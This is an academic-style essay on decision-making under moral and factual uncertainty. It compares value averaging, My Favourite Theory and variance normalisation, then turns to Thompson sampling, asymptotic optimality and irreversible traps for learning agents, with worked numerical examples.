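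| | Miners in A (0.5) | Miners in B (0.5) | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Block B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Block neither | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Kaczmarek and Lloyd quote Parfit's version of this arithmetic in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options* and remark that few people disagree with the conclusion. Blocking neither shaft remains the best choice until the rescuer's credence that the miners are in one particular shaft passes 0.9.

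The rescuer knows that blocking neither shaft is wrong in light of the facts, because anyone who knew where the miners were would block that shaft. Muñoz and Spencer add that the rescuer also knows the facts favour blocking a shaft, since they do so wherever the miners are, and still should not block one. This matters for the case for committing because an agent can be certain that one of two commitments is right and still have no good reason to make either.

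Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, argues that even if the rescuer gambles and happens to save everyone, the act is still wrong because it exposed the miners to an irresponsible risk, and bystanders should blame the rescuer. Andrić contrasts this with Oedipus, whose acts seemed right to him at the time but wrong once he knew whom he had killed and married. Learning where the miners were does not change the verdict on the rescuer in the same way. People who judge acts purely by results will reject this, but even they need a rule to follow before they know the results.

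Frank Jackson's drug case has the same structure but a more lopsided risk. In Field's retelling in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, a doctor is treating a minor but not trivial skin complaint and has three drugs. Drug B will very likely relieve the condition without curing it. One of drugs A and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 10, relief 8 and death −1,000, then at even odds A and C each score −495 and B scores 8. A becomes the better prescription only if the doctor's credence that it is the cure exceeds 0.998.

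An agent that commits to one hypothesis can never choose drug B or blocking neither shaft, because these hedges are not the best option under any hypothesis. Averaging actions does no better with the drugs. The mean of the two recommended prescriptions is half a dose of A and half a dose of C, so the patient is certain to swallow some of the poison.

### Expected choiceworthiness

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends maximising expected choiceworthiness, which is value averaging with moral theories as the hypotheses. It argues that the option with the highest average is the "appropriate" one, meaning the one a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs and options would prefer.

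In one of their examples, a person is unsure whether it is morally worse to cause harm than to allow it. The person can seriously harm many people in order to prevent a slightly greater harm to others, or leave things as they are. The theory on which there is no difference between causing and allowing harm is slightly more credible to this person. The numbers below are illustrative:

| | No difference (0.51) | Important difference (0.49) | Expected choiceworthiness |
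|---|---|---|---|
| Cause the harm | 0 | −100 | −49 |
| Leave things alone | −1 | 0 | −0.51 |

Value averaging recommends leaving things alone. My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory is most credible, recommends causing the harm because one theory has a two-point lead in credence. MacAskill and colleagues call that choice "morally reckless".

MacAskill and colleagues also describe a moral counterpart of the miners case. Susan gives equal credence to the views that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it has significant value. One option is permissible on the first view and extremely wrong on the second, the reverse is true of another, and a third is slightly wrong on both. They think Susan should take the third, even though she is certain that it is wrong. If they are right, no rule that always follows one of the agent's theories can be correct.

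Their general argument is that people don't use different decision rules for different subjects. Makins (2025) notes in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that the weather, elections and financial markets all call for the same decision theory, so anyone who wants an exception for morality has to justify it. One possible justification is that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to speak of their chances. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should value the bet at about 10 cents.

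In a second argument, Sophie is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it could be worth her while to spend a lot on finding out which kind she has, even if she learned nothing about chickens or ethics. MacAskill and colleagues find that bizarre. This argument is probably their best, because many real doubts are mixed in this way.

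Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject the analogy. According to Field, they agree that the doctor should prescribe drug B, but deny that a person's moral beliefs affect what morality requires of them in the way that factual beliefs do. Weatherson's example is Martha, who has concluded, without being certain, that eating meat is permissible. It seems fine for her to order steak, even though tofu carries no moral risk. Field replies that the apparent difference between moral and factual doubt disappears once we account for how unsure the person is, how much is at stake and how good the evidence is. Field's numbers for the case support this. Steak brings 20 points of pleasure and tofu 5, and steak carries a moral penalty of 10 if eating meat is wrong. If these can be added, steak still scores higher, 10 to 5, even if eating meat is wrong, so the intuition that Martha may order it does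 not show that moral risks are irrelevant.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd raise a different difficulty, which concerns optional sacrifices. Suppose a person can stop a runaway trolley from killing five strangers, but would lose their legs doing it. Common-sense morality makes this sacrifice admirable but optional. Maximising expected choiceworthiness makes one choice uniquely appropriate unless the scores tie, however confident the person is that morality permits either. The problem arises because the rule represents each theory with only one number per option. Kaczmarek and Lloyd amend the rule rather than abandon it. They give each option two numbers, one for how strongly the reasons behind it can require it and one for how strongly they can justify it. An option is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative. In their example, refusing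 has a requiring strength of ½ and a justifying strength of 10, while rescuing has 5 for both, so both options are permissible.

### Averaging beliefs and values separately

An agent can start from the right ingredients and still average them in the wrong order. Suppose two people each decide whether to take a gamble that depends on the weather, where declining is worth 0:

| | Probability of rain | Value if it rains | Value if it stays dry | Expected value |
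|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.9 | −1 | +5 | −0.4 |
| Person 2 | 0.1 | +5 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Averaged agent | 0.5 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Both people decline. An agent that averages their probabilities, averages their values and then multiplies the two averages expects a gain of 2 and accepts. It has chosen a dominated option, although calculating an expected value might seem to prevent that.

The error comes from multiplying averages. An expected value is a sum of products, and the mean of a product generally differs from the product of the means. The difference is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In this example, each person gives a high probability to the weather in which the gamble is bad for them, so probability and value have a negative covariance of −1.2 for rain and −1.2 for dry weather. The total, −2.4, is the gap between +2 and −0.4. The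 earlier result that averaging probabilities is equivalent to value averaging doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the hypotheses agree on the value of each outcome, and these two people disagree.

The remedy is to calculate an expected value from each person's own beliefs and values, then average the results. The average is −0.4, so the agent declines.

Averaging probabilities and values separately is correct when the agent's doubts about the two are independent, but wrong when they are linked. Suppose the two rows describe one person's doubts, and that the doubts about the weather and about values are independent. Then there are four combinations, each with a credence of 0.25. The two in the table are worth −0.4 each. The other two, which pair one row's probability with the other row's values, are worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4 each. The mean of all four is 2, so this person should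 accept. If the rows instead describe two actual people, neither holds either of the mixed combinations. Kaczmarek and Lloyd mention, citing Podgorski, that the appropriate choice may depend on such links between moral and factual uncertainty.

Two theorems show how general the problem is for groups. In 1979 the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that, under weak conditions, no method of merging a group's probabilities and values separately can always respect the members' unanimous preferences, unless it lets one member decide everything. Philippe Mongin reached a similar conclusion in 1995 without assuming that probabilities and values are merged separately. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, a group that ranks its options with one set of probabilities and one set of values can respect unanimous preferences only by copying one member, if at all.

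A group that wants one coherent set of beliefs and one coherent set of values may therefore have to adopt those of a single member. Averaging each member's beliefs and values as a package avoids this and never overrides a unanimous preference, but the group can then no longer say separately how likely rain is and how much it would matter. A single agent gives up less, because it can keep one set of credences over combinations of facts and values.

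### Domination by high stakes

Averaging values gives influence to theories on which a lot is at stake, and critics think it gives them too much. Consider these two theories:

| | Theory 1 (0.99) | Theory 2 (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | −10,000 | −90.1 |
| Option B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent is 99% sure that A is better but must still choose B. It may choose A only if its credence in theory 2 is below about one in a thousand. Makins calls this effect *swamping* and distinguishes it from the problem of infinite values, in which an option that is infinitely good under one theory and infinitely bad under another has no defined score. Swamping occurs with finite values and a well-defined answer.

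Makins also notes that swamping and sensitivity to stakes are the same property. Drivers wear seatbelts although they will probably not crash, and most people approve of a rule that takes unlikely disasters into account. In the drug case, even if the doctor is 99% sure that A is the cure, A scores −0.1 against 8 for drug B, and few patients would want the doctor to gamble on A to clear up a skin condition. Anyone who accepts that cannot object to high stakes as such, so their objection must be to the small credence or to the source of theory 2's −10,000.

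Some alarming conclusions come from leaving theories out of the calculation. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries are obliged to give a large share of their income to those in extreme poverty. A quick argument from moral uncertainty is that everybody should give, because giving is required if Singer is right and permissible if he is wrong. MacAskill and colleagues object that keeping the money may be the better choice if Singer is wrong, because people also have reasons to benefit themselves and their families.

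They then estimate the stakes, taking $3,200 as the cost of saving a child's life. They think it would be wrong to refuse to spend $3,200 for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, which suggests that at least ten times as much is at stake if Singer is right as if he is wrong. They are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. By this rough estimate, a person with a credence of 0.1 in Singer's view should give the money, and a person with a credence below 0.01 may keep it. A theory with high stakes still has a lot of influence on the decision, but no longer determines it automatically.

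The reply works less well when credences are tiny. A person can perhaps distinguish a credence of 0.1 from one of 0.01, but can hardly distinguish a billionth from a trillionth. If a theory assigns stakes of a trillion, it adds 1,000 to the score at a credence of a billionth, but only 1 at a credence of a trillionth. The calculation then depends on a number that nobody can estimate, even with more careful work in ethics.

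Makins proposes averaging how strongly the agent would want an option if each theory were true, instead of how much value each theory assigns to it. Suppose the agent would want to avoid A only 50 times as strongly under theory 2 as they would want A under theory 1. Then A scores 9.9 − 5 = 4.9 and wins. Since all the desires belong to one person, this also puts the theories on one scale. But the answer now depends on how much the agent cares, so somebody who would hardly mind having done something terrible is permitted to risk doing it. Makins regards the role for the agent's own ends as an advantage, because decision theory normally concerns how people can best pursue the ends they have, but it moves the procedure away from the question of what morality favours.

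### The missing common scale

The −10,000 in the last table is only meaningful if both theories use the same units. Most numerical theories fix only the ratios between differences in value, for example that the gap between A and B is twice the gap between C and D. Multiplying all of such a theory's numbers by the same positive constant preserves those ratios, so it doesn't change the theory. If we divide theory 2's numbers by 1,000, A is worth −10 under that theory and scores 9.8 overall, so A wins. Dividing by a little over ten would have been enough to make A win.

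Makins separates two sources of this problem. Theories may have such different conceptions of what makes an act choiceworthy that comparing choiceworthiness across them is meaningless. Even when the conceptions match, the theories may lack a common unit, as with two theories that both give priority to worse-off patients and differ only in how much. And some moral codes supply no quantities. The Ten Commandments assign no score to working on the Sabbath, so someone who gives them any credence cannot calculate expected choiceworthiness.

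An agent may not need an exact exchange rate. MacAskill and colleagues describe Rebecca, who is evenly split between the view that a good life is a pleasant one and the view that it is a life of self-realisation. She can choose a life of luxury with almost no self-realisation, a life of study with almost no pleasure, or a mixed life with nearly all of both, missing only one cocktail and one morning of contemplation. Suppose that under each theory her favourite life has a value of 1, the opposite extreme 0, and the mixed life 0.99. If one unit of self-realisation is worth $k$ units of pleasure, the mixed life has the highest expected value whenever $k$ is between 1/99 and 99, so Rebecca can choose well without knowing $k$ precisely. The objection is damaging only when the best choice changes within the range of rates that the agent finds plausible.

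For theories that cannot be compared directly, MacAskill and colleagues defend a method called *variance voting*, which researchers have also tried in trained agents. For each theory, the agent subtracts the mean of the options' values from each value and divides by the standard deviation, a step called *variance normalisation*. Every theory's values then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so no theory gains influence merely because its numbers are large. In the high-stakes example, theory 1's values of 10 and 0 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so they become +1 for A and −1 for B. Theory 2's values become −1 and +1. Option A now scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and theory 2 no longer determines the choice.

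But the method discards too much information about the stakes. With only two options, every theory that prefers one normalises to +1 for that option and −1 for the other, however much is at stake, so the more credible preference always wins. In the choice about causing harm, causing the harm scores 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 and leaving things alone scores −0.02, so the method recommends the option that MacAskill and colleagues called reckless.

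Adding options can restore the difference in stakes between the theories, sometimes for strange reasons. Suppose the person could also do something dreadful, worth −100 under both theories. Nobody would choose it, but it raises the standard deviation of the first theory's values from 0.5 to about 47 and lowers the second's from 50 to about 47. Causing the harm is now ahead by 0.02 under the first theory and behind by 2.12 under the second, so leaving things alone wins easily.

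Adding a third option has reversed the ranking of two others, even though the third is no better than either under any theory. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their account can produce intransitive choices across different situations. An agent could avoid the reversal by normalising over a fixed, wide set of options, but would then have to decide what belongs in the set. MacAskill and colleagues do not offer the method as a replacement for real comparisons between theories, and their case for weighing stakes in full applies where differences in choiceworthiness are comparable across theories.

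Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, prefers to base comparisons on what the theories contain. For instance, two theories might give human welfare the same value for the same reasons and disagree only about animals. Susan could then use human welfare as a shared unit to weigh her options. This preserves real differences in stakes, which variance normalisation tends to erase, but it requires the theories to have some content in common. A utilitarian theory and the Ten Commandments may have none.

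### Hedging and dominated options

Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against Moral Hedging*, offers a counterexample to weighing moral theories in this way and to a larger family of decision rules. He argues that an agent who hedges over moral theories, and is also unsure about the facts, must sometimes choose a dominated option. Value averaging never selects an option that another beats under every hypothesis, but an option can also be dominated across states of the world, and the two kinds of domination can conflict.

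An example of this kind needs a coin toss and two theories with a credence of 0.5 each:

| | Theory 1, heads | Theory 1, tails | Theory 2, heads | Theory 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Option B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Theory 1 is risk-neutral, so under it A is worth its mean payoff, 50. Theory 2 is risk-averse, and under it a gamble is worth the square of the mean of the square roots of its payoffs, which makes A worth $((0+10)/2)^2=25$. B is worth 45 under both theories. The credence-weighted means are 37.5 for A and 45 for B, so the agent chooses B.

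Suppose the agent now sees the coin. If it shows heads, A is worth 100 under theory 1 and 0 under theory 2, so its mean value is 50, compared with 45 for B. If it shows tails, A's mean is again 50. The agent chose B even though it knew it would prefer A whichever way the coin fell.

The agent could avoid this by averaging over theories first, separately for heads and tails, and then over the coin, which would lead it to choose A. But suppose theory 1 is just as averse to risk as theory 2. Then A is worth 25 and B is worth 45 under both theories, so B dominates A across hypotheses. An agent that averages over theories first still chooses A, so neither order avoids both kinds of domination.

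Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision under normative uncertainty*, show that "maximise expected value" can refer to several rules when an agent is unsure about both facts and values. The rules include an ex-ante version, an ex-post version and hybrids, and they recommend different decisions except under a condition that Dietrich and Jabarian identify. In a working paper of the same title, Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) describe the ordinary rule as neutral about moral risk but as taking its attitude to factual risk from the theories. They conditionally defend a rule that takes both attitudes from the theories. MacAskill and colleagues are also open to some aversion to moral risk, provided that the same aversion is the right response to factual risk.

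Their brief reply to Nissan-Rozen is that someone unsure how risk-averse morality requires them to be should not find the dominance principle behind the counterexample plausible. That seems reasonable for the coin case, because preferring A after the toss ignores the risk that A carried beforehand, and under theory 2 that risk is part of what makes A a bad choice.

A defender could also remove the conflict by building the aversion to risk into theory 2's values for outcomes. If these become the square roots of the old ones, A is worth 0 or 10 under theory 2, B is worth about 6.7, and the value of a gamble is simply the mean of the values of its outcomes. When every theory works like this, the order of averaging makes no difference:

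$$\sum_i p_i\sum_s q_s\,v_i(a,s)=\sum_s q_s\sum_i p_i\,v_i(a,s),$$

where $q_s$ is the probability of state $s$ and $v_i(a,s)$ is the value of option $a$ in that state under theory $i$. But theory 2's numbers now run from 0 to 10 and theory 1's from 0 to 100, and the agent needs a new exchange rate between them. Nissan-Rozen traces the counterexample to the assumption that values are comparable across moral theories, and the repair does lead straight back to that assumption.

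## The case for committing to one hypothesis

The argument for averaging values assumes that the agent can give every option a score $W(a)$ and find the highest-scoring option. If it can, committing to a hypothesis will at best tie with averaging values, so defenders of committing usually question the assumption. In ethics, they deny that moral theories share a scale on which their scores can be added. In machine learning, the scores usually exist, but an agent that faces many possible futures may be unable to compute them.

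Committing to one hypothesis makes an agent's decision easier. The agent needs no exchange rate between hypotheses and plans for only one version of the facts at a time. Its action is always one that some hypothesis recommends, rather than a compromise between two. If the task takes many steps, the agent can also pursue the same goal throughout.

### My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option

Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, considers an act that the most plausible ethical system mildly supports and a less plausible one strongly condemns. Someone who averages values across the systems might reject the act because the condemnation is stronger. Gracely argues that ethical frameworks differ so fundamentally that nobody can validly compare the strength of support under one with the strength of opposition under another, and that the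 agent should therefore follow the most defensible system.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) illustrates the difficulty with two theories that look easy to compare. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. If one unit of the sum counts as much as one unit of the mean, then in a population of eight billion, raising one person's well-being by one unit is worth 1 under total utilitarianism and one eight-billionth under average utilitarianism. Average utilitarianism would therefore hardly ever affect a decision. Gustafsson considers any other exchange rate arbitrary and even less plausible.

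My Favourite Theory needs no exchange rate, because the agent follows the most credible theory. Gustafsson and Torpman defended a version of it in 2014. A related rule, *My Favourite Option*, selects the option most likely to be permissible, whichever theories permit it. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, show how the rules differ with a case they call Kira's Dinner. Kira is choosing among three dishes and divides her credence among four moral views. Three are forms of utilitarianism that differ over whose welfare matters: humans only, humans and many other animals but not clams, or all animals. The fourth forbids eating pork.

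| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Chance of being permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible | 30% |

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira orders the pork pie, because Human Welfare has the highest credence and she would enjoy the pie most. Under My Favourite Option, she orders the linguine. Newberry and Ord think averaging values would plausibly lead her to order the curry. If only human welfare matters, little more than her enjoyment of one meal is at stake, but under the other views she may be paying for the slaughter of an animal that matters or breaking an absolute rule.

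Gracely would reply that this comparison of stakes is meaningless. That seems right for No Pork, which does not measure welfare, but much less so for the three utilitarian views, which disagree only about whose welfare counts. If people can compare differences in value across theories, then My Favourite Theory is "in deep trouble", as *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* puts it. Gustafsson describes a compromise from Tarsney, in which the agent averages values within each group of comparable theories and then follows the group with the most credence. Under this compromise, Kira would average over the three utilitarian views, which together have 80% of her credence, and ignore No Pork.

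Neither of the two original rules ever picks a hedge, so both fail in moral versions of the miners case. But My Favourite Theory has an advantage in coherence over My Favourite Option. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three theories. Theory 1 ranks A above B above C, theory 2 ranks B above C above A, and theory 3 ranks C above A above B. The agent holds A, and a trader offers to replace it with C for a small fee. C is better than A under theories 2 and 3, so My Favourite Option favours the swap by 0.6 to 0.4. For further small fees, the trader then offers B in exchange for C, which theories 1 and 2 favour, and finally A in exchange for B, which theories 1 and 3 favour. The agent ends up with A again but has paid three fees, so it is worse off under every theory.

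Philosophers call this a *value pump*. An agent that follows My Favourite Theory would have kept A throughout, because theory 1 ranks it first. Gustafsson and Torpman counted this immunity as an advantage of the rule, though the rule loses it if the favourite theory itself ranks options in a circle.

### How to count theories

The recommendations of My Favourite Theory depend on how moral theories are divided. Newberry and Ord imagine an agent with a credence of 90% in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, the view that people should do whatever is best for themselves. If utilitarianism is divided into ten equally plausible versions, each has a credence of only 9%, so the agent must follow egoism. It may then have to do something that it is 90% sure is wrong, even when it is 90% sure that another option is permissible. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, describes a more extreme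 case, in which the agent follows one theory with a credence of 0.02 over 98 theories with credences of 0.01 each.

Gustafsson and Torpman replied that two theories count as versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain it will never face a choice in which they prescribe different actions. If the ten versions of utilitarianism differ only in how philosophers justify them, they merge into one theory with a probability of 90%, and the agent follows it instead of egoism. But if two of them might someday prescribe different actions, for example about future generations, they stay separate. The agent could then end up following egoism today, even if all ten versions prescribe the same action for today's choice.

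William MacAskill used this gap to construct a counterexample. An agent is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but does not know how much more. The agent therefore splits their credence among so many versions of prioritarianism that utilitarianism, which they think unlikely, becomes the favourite.

Gustafsson replies that critics who object that most of the agent's credence favours another option are relying on something like My Favourite Option, which leads to value pumps. If they object that the versions of prioritarianism obviously belong together, they are assuming a non-arbitrary way to group theories, which My Favourite Theory can adopt. Gustafsson adds that a theory with an arbitrary parameter may deserve less credence for that reason.

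The answer shows that critics have no easy alternative, but it does little to make the rule attractive. Someone must still decide which theories count as one. Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion counts two theories as one only if the agent is certain they will never conflict, and few agents can be certain of that when the theories differ in substance. So in practice the rule favours whichever view has the fewest rival versions.

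### Changing favourites

Despite this defence, Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory because of what happens when an agent's favourite changes. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. It knows that a new philosophical paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not for which. Reading the paper will raise its credence in that theory to 0.6. The agent will then choose between going up and going down, with these values:

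| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper supports theory 1: go up | 5 | 1 |
| Paper supports theory 1: go down | 4 | 4 |
| Paper supports theory 2: go up | 1 | 5 |
| Paper supports theory 2: go down | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, the agent goes up in both cases, because up is always better under the theory the paper supports. If theory 1 is true, the paper supports it with probability 0.6, so always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The expected value is the same if theory 2 is true. Always going down is worth 4 under both theories. The agent can therefore work out before opening the paper that its plan is worse than always going down, whichever theory is true. Gracely's objection doesn't apply here, because each comparison is within a single theory.

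It may seem odd that the available choices depend on what the paper argues, but Gustafsson gives a second case in which a coin toss settles which choice the agent faces. With the same change in credence, following the favourite theory is worth 5.3 under each theory and a fixed alternative is worth 6.

My Favourite Option and variance voting fail in the same way, and Gustafsson argues that any rule that does not compare theories will too. Once the agent has read the paper, such a rule can use only two facts, that the theories disagree and that one is slightly more credible. It seems that the rule must then follow the more credible theory. It could avoid the bad plan only by considering choices that the agent can no longer face.

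An agent could also avoid this problem by committing more firmly, choosing a favourite theory before reading the paper and keeping to it. It will then go up in one case and down in the other. If it commits to theory 1, its plan is worth 4.6 under theory 1 and 2.8 under theory 2, so always going down no longer beats it under both. Gustafsson rejects this solution because the agent must ignore new moral evidence, and because nothing makes the moment of the original commitment special.

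Gustafsson tentatively concludes that averaging values may be the best approach even if every exchange rate is arbitrary. The example shows why, since any fixed rate is enough to avoid the bad plan. Let one unit of value under theory 2 be worth $k$ units under theory 1. If the paper supports theory 1, the advantage of going up over going down is $0.6-1.2k$, which is positive only when $k$ is below 0.5. If it supports theory 2, the advantage is $0.6k-1.2$, which is positive only when $k$ is above 2. No value of $k$ therefore makes the agent go up in both cases.

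This does not make the choice of rate any less arbitrary. Gustafsson argues that even a universal scale of moral value would not help. One version of utilitarianism could assign ten times as much value to everything as another, and the usual arguments for utilitarianism would support both equally well. An agent would have no reason to divide its credence between them one way rather than another, but the division would affect the expected values. My Favourite Theory avoids this problem because it counts versions that always prescribe the same acts as one theory. The only other solution Gustafsson mentions is that rationality might require certainty about morality, which does not help someone who is uncertain.

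### Thompson sampling

A learning agent must also decide how long to keep a commitment as new evidence arrives. A common method is *Thompson sampling*, which Thompson proposed in 1933 for what are now called bandit problems. In these problems, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version for agents whose actions can have long-term effects.

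The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with a probability equal to its credence in that hypothesis. It works out which policy would be best if the hypothesis were true and follows that policy for a while. It then uses everything it has observed to update its credences by Bayes' rule, and draws again from the updated credences, called the *posterior*.

An agent that commits to one hypothesis never needs a policy that works well on average over all its hypotheses, which is usually much harder to find than the best policy for one of them. It can also learn in cases where an agent that averages over them cannot, such as the control problem with an unknown sign, because acting on either sign reveals the true one.

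How long an agent keeps to one hypothesis before drawing another can matter a lot. For example, an agent might start in a corridor with one possible goal 10 steps to its left and another 10 steps to its right. Only one goal holds a reward, both are equally likely to be the one, and the agent can find out which only by reaching one of them. If it draws a hypothesis once and keeps to it, it reaches a goal in 10 steps. If it draws again at every step, it wanders left and right at random and needs 100 steps on average, because each step adds an average of 1 to the square of its distance from the start, and that square is 100 at either goal.

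Holding each draw for $k$ steps, where $k$ divides 10, reduces the average to $100/k$:

| Steps between draws | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to reach a goal | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

Half the time the first goal is the wrong one, and the agent has to walk 20 steps back to the other. An agent that sticks with the first goal it draws takes 20 steps on average to reach the reward, while one that redraws at every step takes 110. No plan can average fewer than 20, so committing does as well here as planning over both hypotheses. Robot policies that settle on one demonstrated mode also benefit from sticking with it.

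Leike and colleagues follow a suggestion by Strens and base the length of the stretch on how far ahead the agent needs to plan. Their agent *discounts* future rewards, giving later rewards less weight. Its *effective horizon* is the number of steps that contain nearly all of this weight. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, just over 95% of the weight falls within the next 29 steps. The agent keeps each draw for one effective horizon, and the share of the weight beyond the horizon shrinks towards zero over time.

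But committing for a long stretch is wasteful if the drawn hypothesis proves false early on. Leike and colleagues construct a case in which the agent sometimes takes a two-step detour to test a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, the agent would do better to turn back after the first step, but it has committed to both. They expect that redrawing at every step could prevent this loss under strong assumptions about discounting, but such frequent redrawing caused the wandering in the corridor.

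### Optimal in the long run

The main theoretical argument for Thompson sampling concerns what happens after a very long time. Let $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ be the highest discounted reward that any policy can expect in environment $\mu$ from time $t$ on, given the history $h_t$ so far, and let $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ be what the agent's own policy $\pi$ can expect. The agent is *asymptotically optimal* if

$$V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

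for every environment $\mu$ that it considers possible. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling achieves this *in mean*, so the expected value of the gap shrinks to zero. The list of environments may be infinite, as long as the agent can number them and the true one is among them. What happens next in an environment may depend on the whole history, and the agent may see only part of what is going on.

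The proof works because the agent's credence in the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it from time to time. If a false hypothesis implies that some untried policy would do better, the agent tests that policy whenever it draws the hypothesis. The remaining hypotheses come to make the same predictions as the true one about what the agent will experience, and their best policies become nearly optimal in the true environment.

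An agent that averages values perfectly may not be asymptotically optimal. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports a proof by Orseau about *Bayes-optimal* agents, which choose the plan with the highest expected value over all their hypotheses. In the class of all computable environments, no such agent with a fixed prior (its initial credences) is asymptotically optimal, even in a weaker sense that only requires the gap from the optimal value to vanish on average over time. The key step in Orseau's proof shows that the agent eventually stops exploring.

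Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example. An agent has two buttons. The left one always pays 0.5. The right one pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it never pays. The agent gives a credence of 0.5 to "never" and 0.25 to the button paying from the start, and spreads the rest over later steps. It discounts by 0.9 per step, and its values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. Pressing the right button once at the start, and going back to the left one if it fails, is worth

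$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.45=0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for never trying. A Bayes-optimal agent must therefore explore early on. But suppose it presses the right button at step 100 and gets nothing. Its credence that the button will ever pay falls to 1/103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the button starts paying at step 1,000, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of time. Thompson sampling would continue to draw, now and then, a hypothesis under which the button has already started to pay, and would eventually discover that it has.

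The Bayes-optimal agent is right to give up given its own credences, because a chance of 1 in 103 does not justify the reward it would lose by trying. Asymptotic optimality instead requires success in every possible environment, however improbable, regardless of how much the agent loses on the way.

Those losses can be large, as an example from Leike and colleagues shows. There are $n+1$ slot machines, and the agent knows that the first pays $1-\varepsilon$, slightly less than 1. One of the others pays exactly 1 and the rest pay 0. A Bayes-optimal agent that is impatient enough relative to $\varepsilon$ plays the first machine forever. Its *regret*, the reward it forgoes compared with an agent that knows the best machine, is $\varepsilon n$ after $n$ plays. An agent using Thompson sampling never plays the first machine, which is a hedge, because every hypothesis it draws recommends one of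 the unknown machines. It tries about $n/2$ of them before it finds the best one, so its regret is about $n/2$. With 100 unknown machines and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the Bayes-optimal agent's regret after 100 plays is 0.1, compared with about 50 for Thompson sampling.

These figures are for an agent that draws again after every play. If it kept each draw for five plays, it would lose five times as much on each wrong machine. How long the agent should commit therefore depends on the task. In the corridor it learns nothing until it arrives, so it should persist, whereas it learns all it needs from a single play of a machine.

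### Traps

Asymptotic optimality also doesn't protect against irreversible mistakes, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current situation. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent can satisfy the definition by entering an inescapable "hell", where every policy is equally bad and so any action is optimal. Leike and colleagues prove a stronger result, that average regret per step goes to zero, but they assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes and that the discounting meets certain conditions.

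Committing to one hypothesis can be dangerous because the agent then ignores how bad its action would be under the others. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.01 that going through a door gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a credence of 0.99 that going through destroys it. Staying outside gives a reward of 0.9 at every step and reveals nothing about the door. An agent that averages values over the two hypotheses stays outside, because going in has an expected reward of only 0.01 per step if destruction counts as zero reward. An agent that uses Thompson sampling goes in as soon as it draws the first hypothesis, and the chance that this happens within 100 draws is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

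Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result about agents that must be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever, and show that any given event will then eventually either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent eventually either is destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second situation incapacitated, because an agent that can't destroy itself has usually lost much of its power to act.

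In the proof, the agent can never rule out a hidden reward. However many times it has tried something, some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far and gives maximal reward forever after one more try. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent must keep trying. If each attempt has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving them all shrinks to zero. With a 1% risk per attempt, the chance of survival is below 1% after 500 attempts.

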